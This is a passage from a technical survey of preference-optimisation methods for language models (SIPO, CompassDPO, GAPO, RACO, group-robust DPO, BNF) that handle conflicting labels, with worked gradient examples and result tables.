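DPO and the methods above choose between two existing responses, even if neither satisfies both criteria. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead generate a third response. They found that in BeaverTails, a dataset of answers to safety-related questions, the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured different responses in 53.8% of pairs, so discarding those pairs would remove over half of the data.

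They first tested the effect of these conflicts with training sets of equal size, in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. In one method, they trained a separate DPO model for each criterion and averaged the models' parameters. Performance fell on both criteria as conflict increased, and at 90% it approached that of the untrained model. However, reducing conflict also narrowed the range of behaviour the developer could get by weighting the criteria differently.

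The gradients of the two DPO losses for a conflicting pair are equal and opposite only when the margin is zero, although Li and colleagues explain the damage by saying the losses are opposites. Weighting the two criteria 0.6 and 0.4 has the same effect as a 60–40 split between people, so the model learns a compromise between the responses but not how to write a better one.

Their method, SIPO, has five steps:

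1. Train one DPO model for each criterion.
2. Generate new responses by combining these models' predictions, with various weights on the criteria.
3. Have the combined models review each response on every criterion and then revise it.
4. Keep a revision only if the models for all the criteria, and several merged versions of them, score it above both original responses. If more than one passes, keep the one with the highest average score.
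5. Train further with DPO, using the new response as the winner against each of the originals. An extra term in the loss keeps the new response likely.

The paper calls the new response Pareto-optimal. The term usually means that no alternative is better on one criterion without being worse on another, but here the response only has to score higher than the two original responses on every criterion. Compared with earlier methods, SIPO improved the helpfulness reward on BeaverTails by 2.1 points on average and the harmlessness reward by 3.0.

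The fourth step depends on models grading text that they helped to write, so an error they share can pass the filter. The scoring formula as printed also omits the reference model's probability. This omission would favour short responses, though it may be a notation error.

SIPO also works only if some response can beat both originals. If a request is partly dangerous, a model can refuse the dangerous part and help with the rest, which may be safer than one original and more useful than the other. But no answer about sleep can be both shorter than *a* and more detailed than *b*. An answer that opens with one sentence of advice and then adds detail might please both groups of users, but it would fail the filter because it is longer than *a*. SIPO therefore can't resolve directly opposite tastes and is better suited to criteria that one answer can satisfy together.

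### When the conflicting labels come from a consistent minority

CompassDPO relies on the ranking the model has already learned, which the majority influences most. If 40% of users consistently prefer detailed answers, their labels get negative margins, just as mistaken labels do. DPO gives such labels extra weight, which limits the majority's margin. But Liu and colleagues treat this extra weight as a fault and call it gradient dominance.

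Suppose every pair in a batch compares *a* with *b*, 60% of the labels prefer *a*, and the margin already favours *a*. The other 40% have the same negative margin, so they share the mixing budget equally. A budget of 0.3 spread over 40% of the pairs gives each of them a $w$ of 0.75. The total weight in favour of *a* is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9, so a 60–40 split trains the model as a 90–10 split would. If the minority is 30% or smaller, the budget is large enough to reverse all its labels, and the margin has no finite limit. This calculation leaves out the cap on high losses.

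The delay before mixing starts doesn't prevent this, because a consistent minority still disagrees with the model after the delay. The budget limits the number of labels reversed, and performance was stable for budgets between 0.05 and 0.4. But a developer can't tell from the budget whether the reversed labels were mistakes.

To show that CompassDPO selects the right pairs, Liu and colleagues examined the 1,469 examples that it mixed while training Llama-3.2-3B. A separate reward model disagreed with the label in 1,328 of them (90%), which supports the selection if the reward model is right about those pairs. However, a reward model trained on pooled preferences would also disagree with a consistent minority, so its agreement with CompassDPO can't show whether the labels are mistaken or reflect a minority's preferences.

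In another experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the high-loss examples completely instead of limiting their influence. This slightly reduced unsafe answers, but it also lowered scores for knowledge and conversation and made the model refuse more harmless requests. They conclude that many high-loss pairs are hard examples worth learning from, so their method preserves some of these pairs' influence.

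The selection method of Zhang and colleagues carries a similar risk, since it discards a label when the other criteria outweigh it. They define conflict as arising mainly from poor data, not from real trade-offs between criteria, so they assume little legitimate disagreement will be lost. However, they advise developers to consider whether their criteria are fair. In CoDPO, a minority loses influence only if its choices score badly on the developer's criterion. This rule is at least explicit, and it can reduce a majority's influence too. SIPO keeps both sides' judgements at the start, but its last step pushes down both original responses, including the one a minority may have liked.

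The main experiments on these four methods don't separate minority labels from mistaken ones. The flipped labels in the CompassDPO tests were all errors by design, and the other three papers studied conflicts between criteria. A direct test would use two datasets with the same share of opposing labels, one in which researchers flip labels at random and one in which the opposing labels come from users who consistently prefer detailed answers. The researchers could then measure how well each trained model predicts those users' choices on new pairs. If the dataset identifies its annotators, developers can also check whether the labels a method reverses or discards come mostly from the same few people.

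## Finding one update for several groups

Changing the weight or label of one pair at a time does not account for which pairs were labelled by the same group or under the same criterion. If the dataset records this, a developer can compute a separate gradient for each group or criterion and choose a training step that takes all of them into account. Some methods look for a step that lowers every group's loss. Others put the most weight on the group with the highest loss, even if another group's loss then rises.

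### Conflicting gradients and common improvements

Each group $k$ has an improvement direction $g_k$, the negative of its loss gradient. A small step $d$ lowers the group's loss by about the dot product $g_k\cdot d$, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates. Two groups' gradients conflict when $g_1\cdot g_2$ is negative, because a small step along either group's improvement direction then raises the other's loss.

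Suppose a model has only two parameters. Increasing the first shortens every answer, and increasing the second lengthens only answers about cooking. One group has labelled only answers about sleep and prefers short ones, so $g_1=(1,0)$. Another group has labelled only answers about cooking and prefers long ones, with $g_2=(-3,1)$. The dot product is −3, so the gradients conflict. A step along their average, (−1, 0.5), lowers the second group's loss at a rate of 3.5 but raises the first group's at a rate of 1.

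Multiple-gradient descent, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, replaces the plain average with the shortest of all the weighted averages:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_k\alpha_k g_k\Big\|^2,\qquad \alpha_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\alpha_k=1$$

With weight $t$ on the second group, the weighted average is $(1-4t,\,t)$ and its squared length is $1-8t+17t^2$. This is smallest at $t=4/17$, which gives the step $(1/17,\,4/17)$. Its dot product with each group's direction is $1/17$, so both losses fall at the same rate. The step shortens all answers slightly but lengthens cooking answers by more, which fits both sets of labels. The first group may also want short answers about cooking, but its data contain no evidence of this, so its loss improves while those answers get longer.

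If the shortest average is zero, no direction improves every loss. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such a point Pareto-critical. With two groups, this happens when the improvement directions are exactly opposite or one of them is zero, so a negative dot product alone doesn't rule out a common improvement. With three groups, directions at 120 degrees to each other can also cancel, even though any two of the groups could improve together.

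Pareto optimality is stricter than Pareto criticality because it rules out better parameter settings anywhere, not only nearby. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-critical, but the reverse isn't always true, just as a flat point on a curve isn't always its lowest.

### Opposite labels on the same pair

Now suppose that both groups judge the same two sleep answers, one group always prefers *a*, and the other always prefers *b*. Let $\Delta=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(b\mid x)$. The DPO gradients for opposite labels lie along the same line, so the two improvement directions are

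$$g_A=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Delta,\qquad g_B=-\beta\,\sigma(m)\,\Delta$$

No update helps both groups, whatever the margin. For any step $d$, the sign of $\Delta\cdot d$ determines which group gains, and the other group loses. If $\Delta\cdot d$ is zero, the step changes neither loss to first order.

Multiple-gradient descent would therefore leave the policy at its starting point. Training starts from a margin of zero, so the policy would keep the reference model's odds of *a* against *b* even if one group were ten times the size of the other, whereas pooled DPO would shift the odds towards the larger group's preference.

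When the labels within each group are not unanimous, the same update can lower every group's loss up to a point. If 90% of one group's labels and 60% of the other's prefer *a*, both losses fall as the margin rises from 0 to 0.41. Beyond that, the second group's loss rises, while the first group's keeps falling until 2.20. Every margin between 0.41 and 2.20 is Pareto-critical. Multiple-gradient descent stops at 0.41, while DPO on the pooled labels of two equally large groups would settle at 1.10.

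With several shared pairs, groups that disagree on all of them still have exactly opposite gradients if every margin is the same, as at the start of training. Once the margins differ, one update can improve the objectives of both groups by favouring each group on different pairs. Chen and colleagues give an example with two pairs, on which two criteria always disagree. The policy is neutral on the first pair, but its margin on the second favours the second criterion by 2. The improvement directions are (−1, 1.76) for the first criterion and (1, −0.24) for the second, where each coordinate controls one pair. The step (1, 1) moves the policy towards the second criterion on the first pair and towards the first criterion on the second pair, improving both at a rate of 0.76.

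This trade works because DPO gives more weight to labels that the policy contradicts. On the second pair, the first criterion's label has a weight of 0.88 and the second's has 0.12, so the first criterion gains more there than the second loses. Such trades make the two margins more equal and end when the margins match, but they can't produce an answer that satisfies both criteria.

A common update can be more useful when the groups have labelled different prompts or responses, as in the cooking example, or when the model can tell the groups apart. When the prompt states the preference, the margin is again $u+sv$, where $u$ is the general lean towards *a* and $v$ is the effect of the statement. At the start of training, the groups' improvement directions in $(u,v)$ are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Their shortest average is (0, 0.5), which makes the model follow the statement more closely without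 adding a general lean towards either answer.

### GAPO

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply multiple-gradient descent to reinforcement learning in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*. Their method, GAPO, uses PPO to compute a gradient for each criterion from its own reward model. They point out that multiple-gradient descent improves all criteria at the same rate, even when one is nearly optimal and another is far from it. The smallest gradient also tends to dominate the direction of the update. In the cooking example, the first group gets a weight of 13/17, although the second group's gradient is more than three times as long.

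GAPO shortens long gradients before it looks for the shortest average:

$$\hat g_k=\frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|^{\,p}}$$

The exponent $p$ is 1 or 2 in the experiments and is unrelated to the share of labels. Li and colleagues prove that for very small steps, each criterion then improves in proportion to the length of its original gradient raised to the power $p$. The two lengths in the example are 1 and 3.16, so the second group improves 3.16 times as fast as the first when $p$ is 1, and ten times as fast when $p$ is 2.

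They interpret a long gradient as a sign that a criterion has more room to improve. But a gradient's length also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying one reward by ten makes its gradient ten times longer without changing what the reward model prefers. With $p$ at 1, this rescaling does not change the direction of the update, which is an advantage over both plain multiple-gradient descent and $p$ at 2.

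A variant called P-GAPO is for users who care more about one criterion. It scales each gradient to length 1 and adds them up with the user's weights $\lambda_k$, instead of searching for the shortest average. The resulting update can make a criterion worse, since the theorem that guarantees a common improvement for GAPO does not apply to P-GAPO. In the cooking example, both groups improve only if the first group's weight is between 0.487 and 0.513. At 0.6, the second group's loss rises.

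GAPO's theorems show that the update improves every criterion unless the current point is Pareto-critical, and specify how fast each criterion improves relative to the others. They don't establish the abstract's claim that GAPO converges towards a Pareto-optimal solution. To save memory, Li and colleagues calculate the weights from the gradients of the model's last layer alone, so a combination that helps both criteria in that layer may not help both across the whole model.

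Their experiments use two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than groups of people. They trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, then tested it on that dataset and on HH-RLHF. Among the baselines, Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, and Fast RL adjusts the weights of the two rewards during training. The table gives average reward model scores, where higher is better.

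| Method | Helpful, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF | Harmless, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| PPO, helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| PPO, harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
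| GAPO, *p* = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, *p* = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

On every score, both versions of GAPO beat all three methods that balance the criteria. However, the same reward models supplied the training signal and the test scores, so some of the gain could come from exploiting their flaws. As a partial check, GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the untrained model on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GAPO with $p$ at 1 again did better than Safe RLHF. It also did much better than the version with $p$ at 2, a gap that had not appeared in the reward models' scores.

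The table omits the simplest alternative, PPO on a fixed, equally weighted sum of the two rewards, but Li and colleagues compared P-GAPO with fixed sums at other weights. P-GAPO mostly did better when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse when it was 0.2 or 0.8. Changing the gradients evidently matters less when the user strongly favours one criterion.

### RACO

RACO, the method of Chen and colleagues, needs no reward models. It takes preference pairs labelled separately for each criterion and the user's weights $w_i$, and computes a DPO loss for each criterion. Multiple-gradient descent does not use such weights and can stop at any Pareto-critical point, so RACO builds on conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a 2021 method that starts from an average of the gradients and corrects it.

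Let $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$ be the weighted improvement direction. CAGrad searches the steps within a certain distance of $g_0$ for the one that does most for the criterion that gains least:

$$\max_{d}\ \min_i\ g_i\cdot d\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the correction's length to a fraction of the length of $g_0$. In the cooking example with equal weights, $g_0$ is (−1, 0.5) and has length 1.12, so with $c$ at 0.4 the correction can be at most 0.45 long. The best correction points in the first group's direction and gives an update of (−0.55, 0.5). The first group's loss still rises, but only about half as fast as before, so CAGrad can reduce the harm to a group without removing it. To stop the rise, $c$ would have to be at least 0.89.

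The correction points along a mixture of the criteria's gradients, and CAGrad may give most of that mixture to a criterion the user hardly cares about. RACO prevents this by clipping each criterion's share of the mixture to at most the user's weight $w_i$. It then rescales the correction to its full length.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example of two disputed pairs, where the user gives the first criterion a weight of 0.05 and the second 0.95. The losses start at 1.41 for the first criterion and 0.41 for the second. CAGrad gives the first criterion a share of 0.69 and the second 0.31. Clipping cuts the first share to 0.05 and leaves the second unchanged, so after rescaling the first criterion makes up 14% of the mixture.

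| Method | First loss, 1 step | Second loss, 1 step | First loss, 100 steps | Second loss, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO | 1.47 | 0.37 | 2.87 | 0.06 |
| CAGrad | 1.39 | 0.39 | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| RACO | 1.51 | 0.33 | 2.19 | 0.12 |

Only CAGrad's first step improves both criteria. RACO's first step harms the low-weight criterion even more than weighted DPO's does, partly because adding the correction makes the step longer. Clipping makes the update follow the user's weights more closely, but here it also prevents the step from improving both criteria.

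For any $c$ below 1 and a sufficiently small step size, the convergence proof shows that if the parameters settle, they settle at a critical point of the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i\mathcal{L}_i$, where its gradient is zero. Any such point is also Pareto-critical. Ordinary weighted DPO targets the same points, so the theorem doesn't show that RACO reaches a better compromise. In the example, the weighted loss has a single minimum, where the two criteria's losses are 3.00 and 0.05. All three methods would end there, and they differ after 100 steps only because they approach it at different rates.

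Chen and colleagues also prove that with two criteria, clipping never reduces the guaranteed fall in the weighted loss at each step. The proof compares RACO with unclipped CAGrad, not with weighted DPO. Both proofs use exact gradients, while real training estimates them from small batches. In a language model, the weighted loss can have many critical points and training usually stops before reaching one, so taking different steps can produce a different model, and experiments are needed to show whether it is better.

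### RACO on summaries and safety

For summarisation, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human labels determined which summary was better in quality, and the shorter summary was always labelled more concise. The two labels conflicted for 60% of the pairs.

Those conflicting pairs can't improve both quality and conciseness at the start of training, so any common improvement has to come from the other 40%. Let $A$ be the contribution of the agreeing pairs to the improvement direction for quality, and $C$ the contribution of the conflicting pairs. While all the margins are zero, the direction for quality is $A+C$ and the direction for conciseness is $A-C$. With equal weights, the average is $A$, so the conflicting pairs already have no effect on the weighted DPO update at this point. With weights of 0.8 on quality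 and 0.2 on conciseness, the average is $A+0.6C$, and conciseness may get worse. A correction should therefore help most when the weights are unequal.

The results fit this. With unequal weights, weighted DPO and AMoPO, another method without reward models, generally improved the favoured criterion at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. The researchers measured this by how strongly the model's probabilities favoured the winner on each criterion in 2,000 held-out pairs. They also scored new summaries of 2,000 posts for quality and faithfulness to the original. RACO again offered better trade-offs, most clearly with unequal weights.

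For safety, the criteria were helpfulness and harmlessness. Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. GPT-5.1 compared the answers, giving priority to harmlessness. The table shows RACO's win rate against each baseline for three weights on helpfulness.

| Model | Baseline | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Weighted DPO | 63.9% | 50.6% | 53.0% |
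| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AMoPO | 78.9% | 59.0% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Weighted DPO | 57.8% | 64.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AMoPO | 43.4% | 49.4% | 54.2% |
| Gemma3-4B-Instruct | Weighted DPO | 47.6% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| Gemma3-4B-Instruct | AMoPO | 45.8% | 47.0% | 63.9% |
| Gemma3-4B-Base | Weighted DPO | 57.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemma3-4B-Base | AMoPO | 66.3% | 71.1% | 76.5% |

RACO won more than half the time in 18 of the 24 comparisons, including all eight with a weight of 0.8. But the test set probably had only 83 prompts, because every percentage in the table matches a whole or half number of wins out of 83. With so few prompts, a win rate needs to be above roughly 61% to be clearly better than chance. Nine of the win rates are that high, and only three of those are against weighted DPO.

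Chen and colleagues also used different values of $c$ for different models, from 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models to 0.8 for the base models. When they varied $c$ from 0.35 to 0.45 on summaries, larger values gave slightly better quality but longer text. A developer who adopts RACO therefore has to tune $c$ as well as the weights.

### Giving weight to the group with the highest loss

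A developer may decide that some groups should lose ground so that the worst-served group can gain. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the highest loss of any group:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{k}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_k)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the data from group $k$. (The method shares the abbreviation GRPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.) At each step, the algorithm draws a pair and raises the weight of that pair's group by a factor that grows with the loss. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and takes a weighted DPO step. Groups with a high cumulative loss come to dominate training. The algorithm also corrects for group size, so that small groups don't fall behind merely because it draws their pairs less often.

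When two groups give one pair opposite labels, the higher of their two losses is smallest at a margin of zero, where both losses are 0.69. Group-robust training moves the policy to that point from either side, so it raises one group's loss to lower the other's.

The highest loss can also belong to a group whose labels are inconsistent. Suppose 90% of one group's labels prefer *a*, while the other group labels the pair at random. At any positive margin the second group has the higher loss, and that loss falls only as the margin moves back towards zero. Training to reduce the highest loss would therefore stop the model from learning what the first group clearly prefers. Pooled DPO with equally large groups would still reach a margin of 0.85, because the random labels only weaken the first group's preference.

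Ramesh and colleagues largely avoid this interference by naming the group in the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. They prove that, for a given reward function, the best policy for the worst-off group then has the same formula as in ordinary training. The group weights therefore matter only if the model can't fit every group at once or training ends early. They expect no significant advantage from their method when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. They also prove that training converges when the loss is convex, as it is when only the last layer is trained, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

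Ramesh and colleagues used the opinions of real groups, whereas the GAPO and RACO experiments balance criteria. They trained Gemma-2B on GlobalOpinionQA survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The winning response was the most popular answer in each country, and the losing response was a randomly chosen alternative. For this test they replaced the DPO loss with IPO, which trains towards a fixed margin instead of rewarding ever larger ones. Compared with ordinary IPO, the group-robust version lowered the highest loss among the countries, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries.

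The survey respondents gave their opinions but did not compare two responses from a language model. Using the most popular answer also removes disagreement within each country. A Nigerian's minority view would appear in the data only as a possible losing response.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where the groups are unknown. Like EM-DPO, its method alternates between sorting users into clusters and retraining, but it fits reward models instead of policies and puts each user in a single cluster. It then uses PPO to train one policy, each round raising the reward of the cluster with the lowest average reward. *MPO* (2025) shows that this generalises training on a weighted sum of rewards, with the weights set to their least favourable values instead of being fixed in advance.

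These experiments used simulated groups. In the larger experiment, GPT-4 was used to simulate users with different preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a single reward model on mixtures of preference data from two groups and measured how often it correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority users per minority user | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
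| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With separate reward models and max–min training, Tulu2-7B's answers beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time for one group and 60.0% for the other, as judged by GPT-4. With a single reward model, the rates were 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal in size, and 55.1% and 45.1% when the first group was ten times as large. Most of the second group's drop had occurred by the time the first group was twice as large. The max–min model seems to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so it is best compared with the single reward model trained on equal numbers. The difference for the second group is then 8 percentage points, or about four of the 50 test prompts.

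Max–min training also has to compare reward levels between groups, which can't be inferred from preference pairs. As Shirali and colleagues noted, comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to every reward in one cluster changes none of its members' predicted choices, but it could make the other cluster look worse off, so that training switches to favouring it. The group-robust DPO loss doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on differences between rewards.

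## What goes wrong when responses are pushed down

Whatever weight a method gives to each group, part of every training step lowers the probability of some responses, and the effects of this are harder to predict than those of raising a response's probability. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1. When a user approves a response, its probability should rise and the total for the others should fall. If the user disapproves instead, the probability that the response loses has to go to other responses, but the feedback doesn't identify which ones. The outcome therefore depends on which responses are already likely under the model and on how its parameters link one response to another.

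### Where the removed probability goes

A model computes a number called a logit, $z$, for each option and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the sleep question has only three possible responses. The model writes the short answer *a* 30% of the time and the detailed answer *b* 10% of the time. The other 60% of the time it writes *c*, a vague remark that everyone sleeps differently, which nobody has rated. The slopes of $\log\pi_b$ are

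$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_b}{\partial z_b}=1-\pi_b,\qquad \frac{\partial\log\pi_b}{\partial z_j}=-\pi_j\quad(j\ne b)$$

A step that lowers $\log\pi_b$ therefore reduces *b*'s logit and raises the logit of each other response in proportion to that response's current probability. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1.

| Response | Before | After an approval of *a* | After a disapproval of *b* |
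|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 30% | 59% | 26% |
| *b* | 10% | 9% | 3% |
| *c* (unrated) | 60% | 32% | 71% |

Disapproval of *b* also makes *a* less likely, although nobody disapproved of *a*. All the probability that *a* and *b* lose goes to *c*. For a small step, a response other than *b* gains probability only if its current probability is above $\sum_{j\ne b}\pi_j^2-\pi_b(1-\pi_b)$, which is 0.36 here.

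In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) prove for a simple classifier that pushing down one option always raises the probability of the most likely of the other options. The remaining options tend to lose probability when the model already concentrates it on a few options, and they lose more when the disapproved option was already rare. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

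A preference pair offers some protection. If *a* and *b* are single tokens that answer the same prompt, the $\pi_j$ terms cancel in the DPO gradient. The step raises *a*'s logit, lowers *b*'s by the same amount and leaves *c*'s unchanged, so *a* always becomes more likely. Longer responses lose this protection because their contexts differ after the first few tokens, so the upward push no longer cancels the side effects of the downward one. Even with single tokens, the protection fails if updating the model's shared parameters to change one logit also changes the others.

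### The squeezing effect during DPO

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in language models by training Pythia and Qwen models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs at a time. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the likelihood of the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these became less likely during DPO training.

Ren and Sutherland then measured the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position, given the preferred response up to that point. The sum over these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves more slowly, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and they suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why some models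 repeat phrases after DPO.

The effect is worst for responses that are already unlikely, so one possible remedy is to make the rejected responses more likely before DPO. In a test of this, one model was fine-tuned on both responses in each pair and another on the preferred responses alone, and both then had the same DPO training. Before DPO, ChatGPT preferred the first model's answers in 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them in 69% and Claude in 60%.

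*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that take images as well as text. It attributes the squeezing to rejected responses that the model already ranks low, where the loss is small but the downward push is still large and noisy. On this account, the problem is the unregulated push, which developers can limit, rather than preference optimisation itself. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same analysis to Group Relative Policy Optimization and proposes a score for finding harmful tokens before an update.

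### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show that preferred responses can lose probability even when each is a single token. They define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the preference loss also falls. Displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

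In their simplest experiment, they trained a model with DPO on one prompt, which contained a statement to agree or disagree with. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Opposing answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
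| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Some of the probability went to harmless variants of the preferred word, such as "No" with a space in front. But training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" also made it more likely to say "Yes".

This happens because of how a model computes logits. The model summarises the text so far in a vector, its internal state, and a token's logit is the dot product of that state with the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, for illustration, that the first coordinate measures how negative a word is and the second how casual it is, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 0) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the step is in the direction (−1, 1), and it changes the logits by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes".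 "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both because the step makes the model less negative. Real training also changes the tokens' vectors, and Razin and colleagues' theory accounts for this.

For longer responses, they derive a similarity score called CHES from the model's internal states. The score is $H^+\cdot H^--\|H^+\|^2$, where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the states along the preferred and the rejected response. When they trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this fall. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. Labelling the short sleep answer as better than the detailed one may therefore risk more displacement than the opposite label.

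Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained them to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Pushing down one refusal had made the other less likely too. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also raised it, but by less.

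### A penalty that does not fade

The first slope above, $1-\pi$, also explains why approvals are more stable than disapprovals. An approval raises a token's logit and a disapproval lowers it, both in proportion to $1-\pi$. Approvals therefore have less effect as they make the token more likely, while disapprovals have more effect as they make it rarer. For example, $1-\pi$ grows from 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.99 at a probability of 0.01.

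Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, blame this growth for the collapse of models trained on a plain sum of log-probabilities. But the push can grow no larger than 1. The larger problem is that it never fades, so the log-probability can fall without limit.

DPO's weight, $\sigma(-m)$, shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, but Mao and colleagues argue that it shrinks too slowly for mathematical data, where two solutions may differ by one token. In their example, the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. If the reference model gave both digits the same probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the margin is only 0.28 and the weight is 0.43, hardly below its starting value of 0.5.

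Their alternative, the Bidirectional Negative Feedback (BNF) loss, uses "negative feedback" in the engineering sense of a change that weakens itself. It trains on approved and disapproved responses alike. Ordinary training on a response aims for a probability of 1 for each of its tokens. BNF instead uses the target $\min(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\,1)$, which it treats as a constant when computing the gradient. Apart from a division by the response's length, the push on the token's logit is the target minus the current probability:

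$$\text{push}=\begin{cases}\pi\,\dfrac{1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} & \text{if }\pi<\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\\[2mm] 1-\pi & \text{if }\pi\ge\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\end{cases}$$

The push is strongest at the reference model's probability and fades in both directions. For a token that the reference model gives a probability of 0.2, the sizes are:

| Current probability | Ordinary log-probability loss | BNF |
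|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

BNF divides the rest of its target among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. In the gradient, this shrinks the change to every logit by the same factor. A disapproval therefore still moves probability to the same tokens, mostly the most likely ones, but in smaller amounts.

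In BNF, an approval and a disapproval of the same response push equally hard in opposite directions, so the majority determines the direction, as in KTO with equal weights. BNF also shares KTO's weakness that approvals do little for a response that others have already pushed down. When a response has a probability of 0.02, an approval gives a push of 0.08, compared with 0.98 in ordinary fine-tuning.

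Mao and colleagues tested BNF on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BNF kept more mathematical ability than DPO (77.0% against 70.5% on GSM8K) but gained less on Arena-Hard, a test built from real users' requests (54.8% against 60.4%, adjusted for length). On Mistral-7B, BNF scored lower than DPO on GSM8K (39.7% against 42.2%) but higher on Arena-Hard (35.2% against 29.8%). KTO scored higher than BNF on all four reasoning tests with Llama, although Mao and colleagues say that BNF has the lowest "alignment tax", meaning the loss of reasoning ability from preference training. BNF's advantage is that it has the best average rank across both kinds of test. Reward models supplied all the labels, so the experiments contain no disagreements between users.

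### Proximalized Preference Optimization

BNF limits the size of the downward push. PRO, the method of Guo and colleagues, limits how much probability the unrated responses can gain. It starts from an identity that is easy to check for one pair, since $\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)=m$. If a share $p$ of the labels prefer *a*, the DPO loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)=-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)m-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

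Only the first term on the right depends on the labels. The second, the regulariser, is smallest when $m$ is zero.

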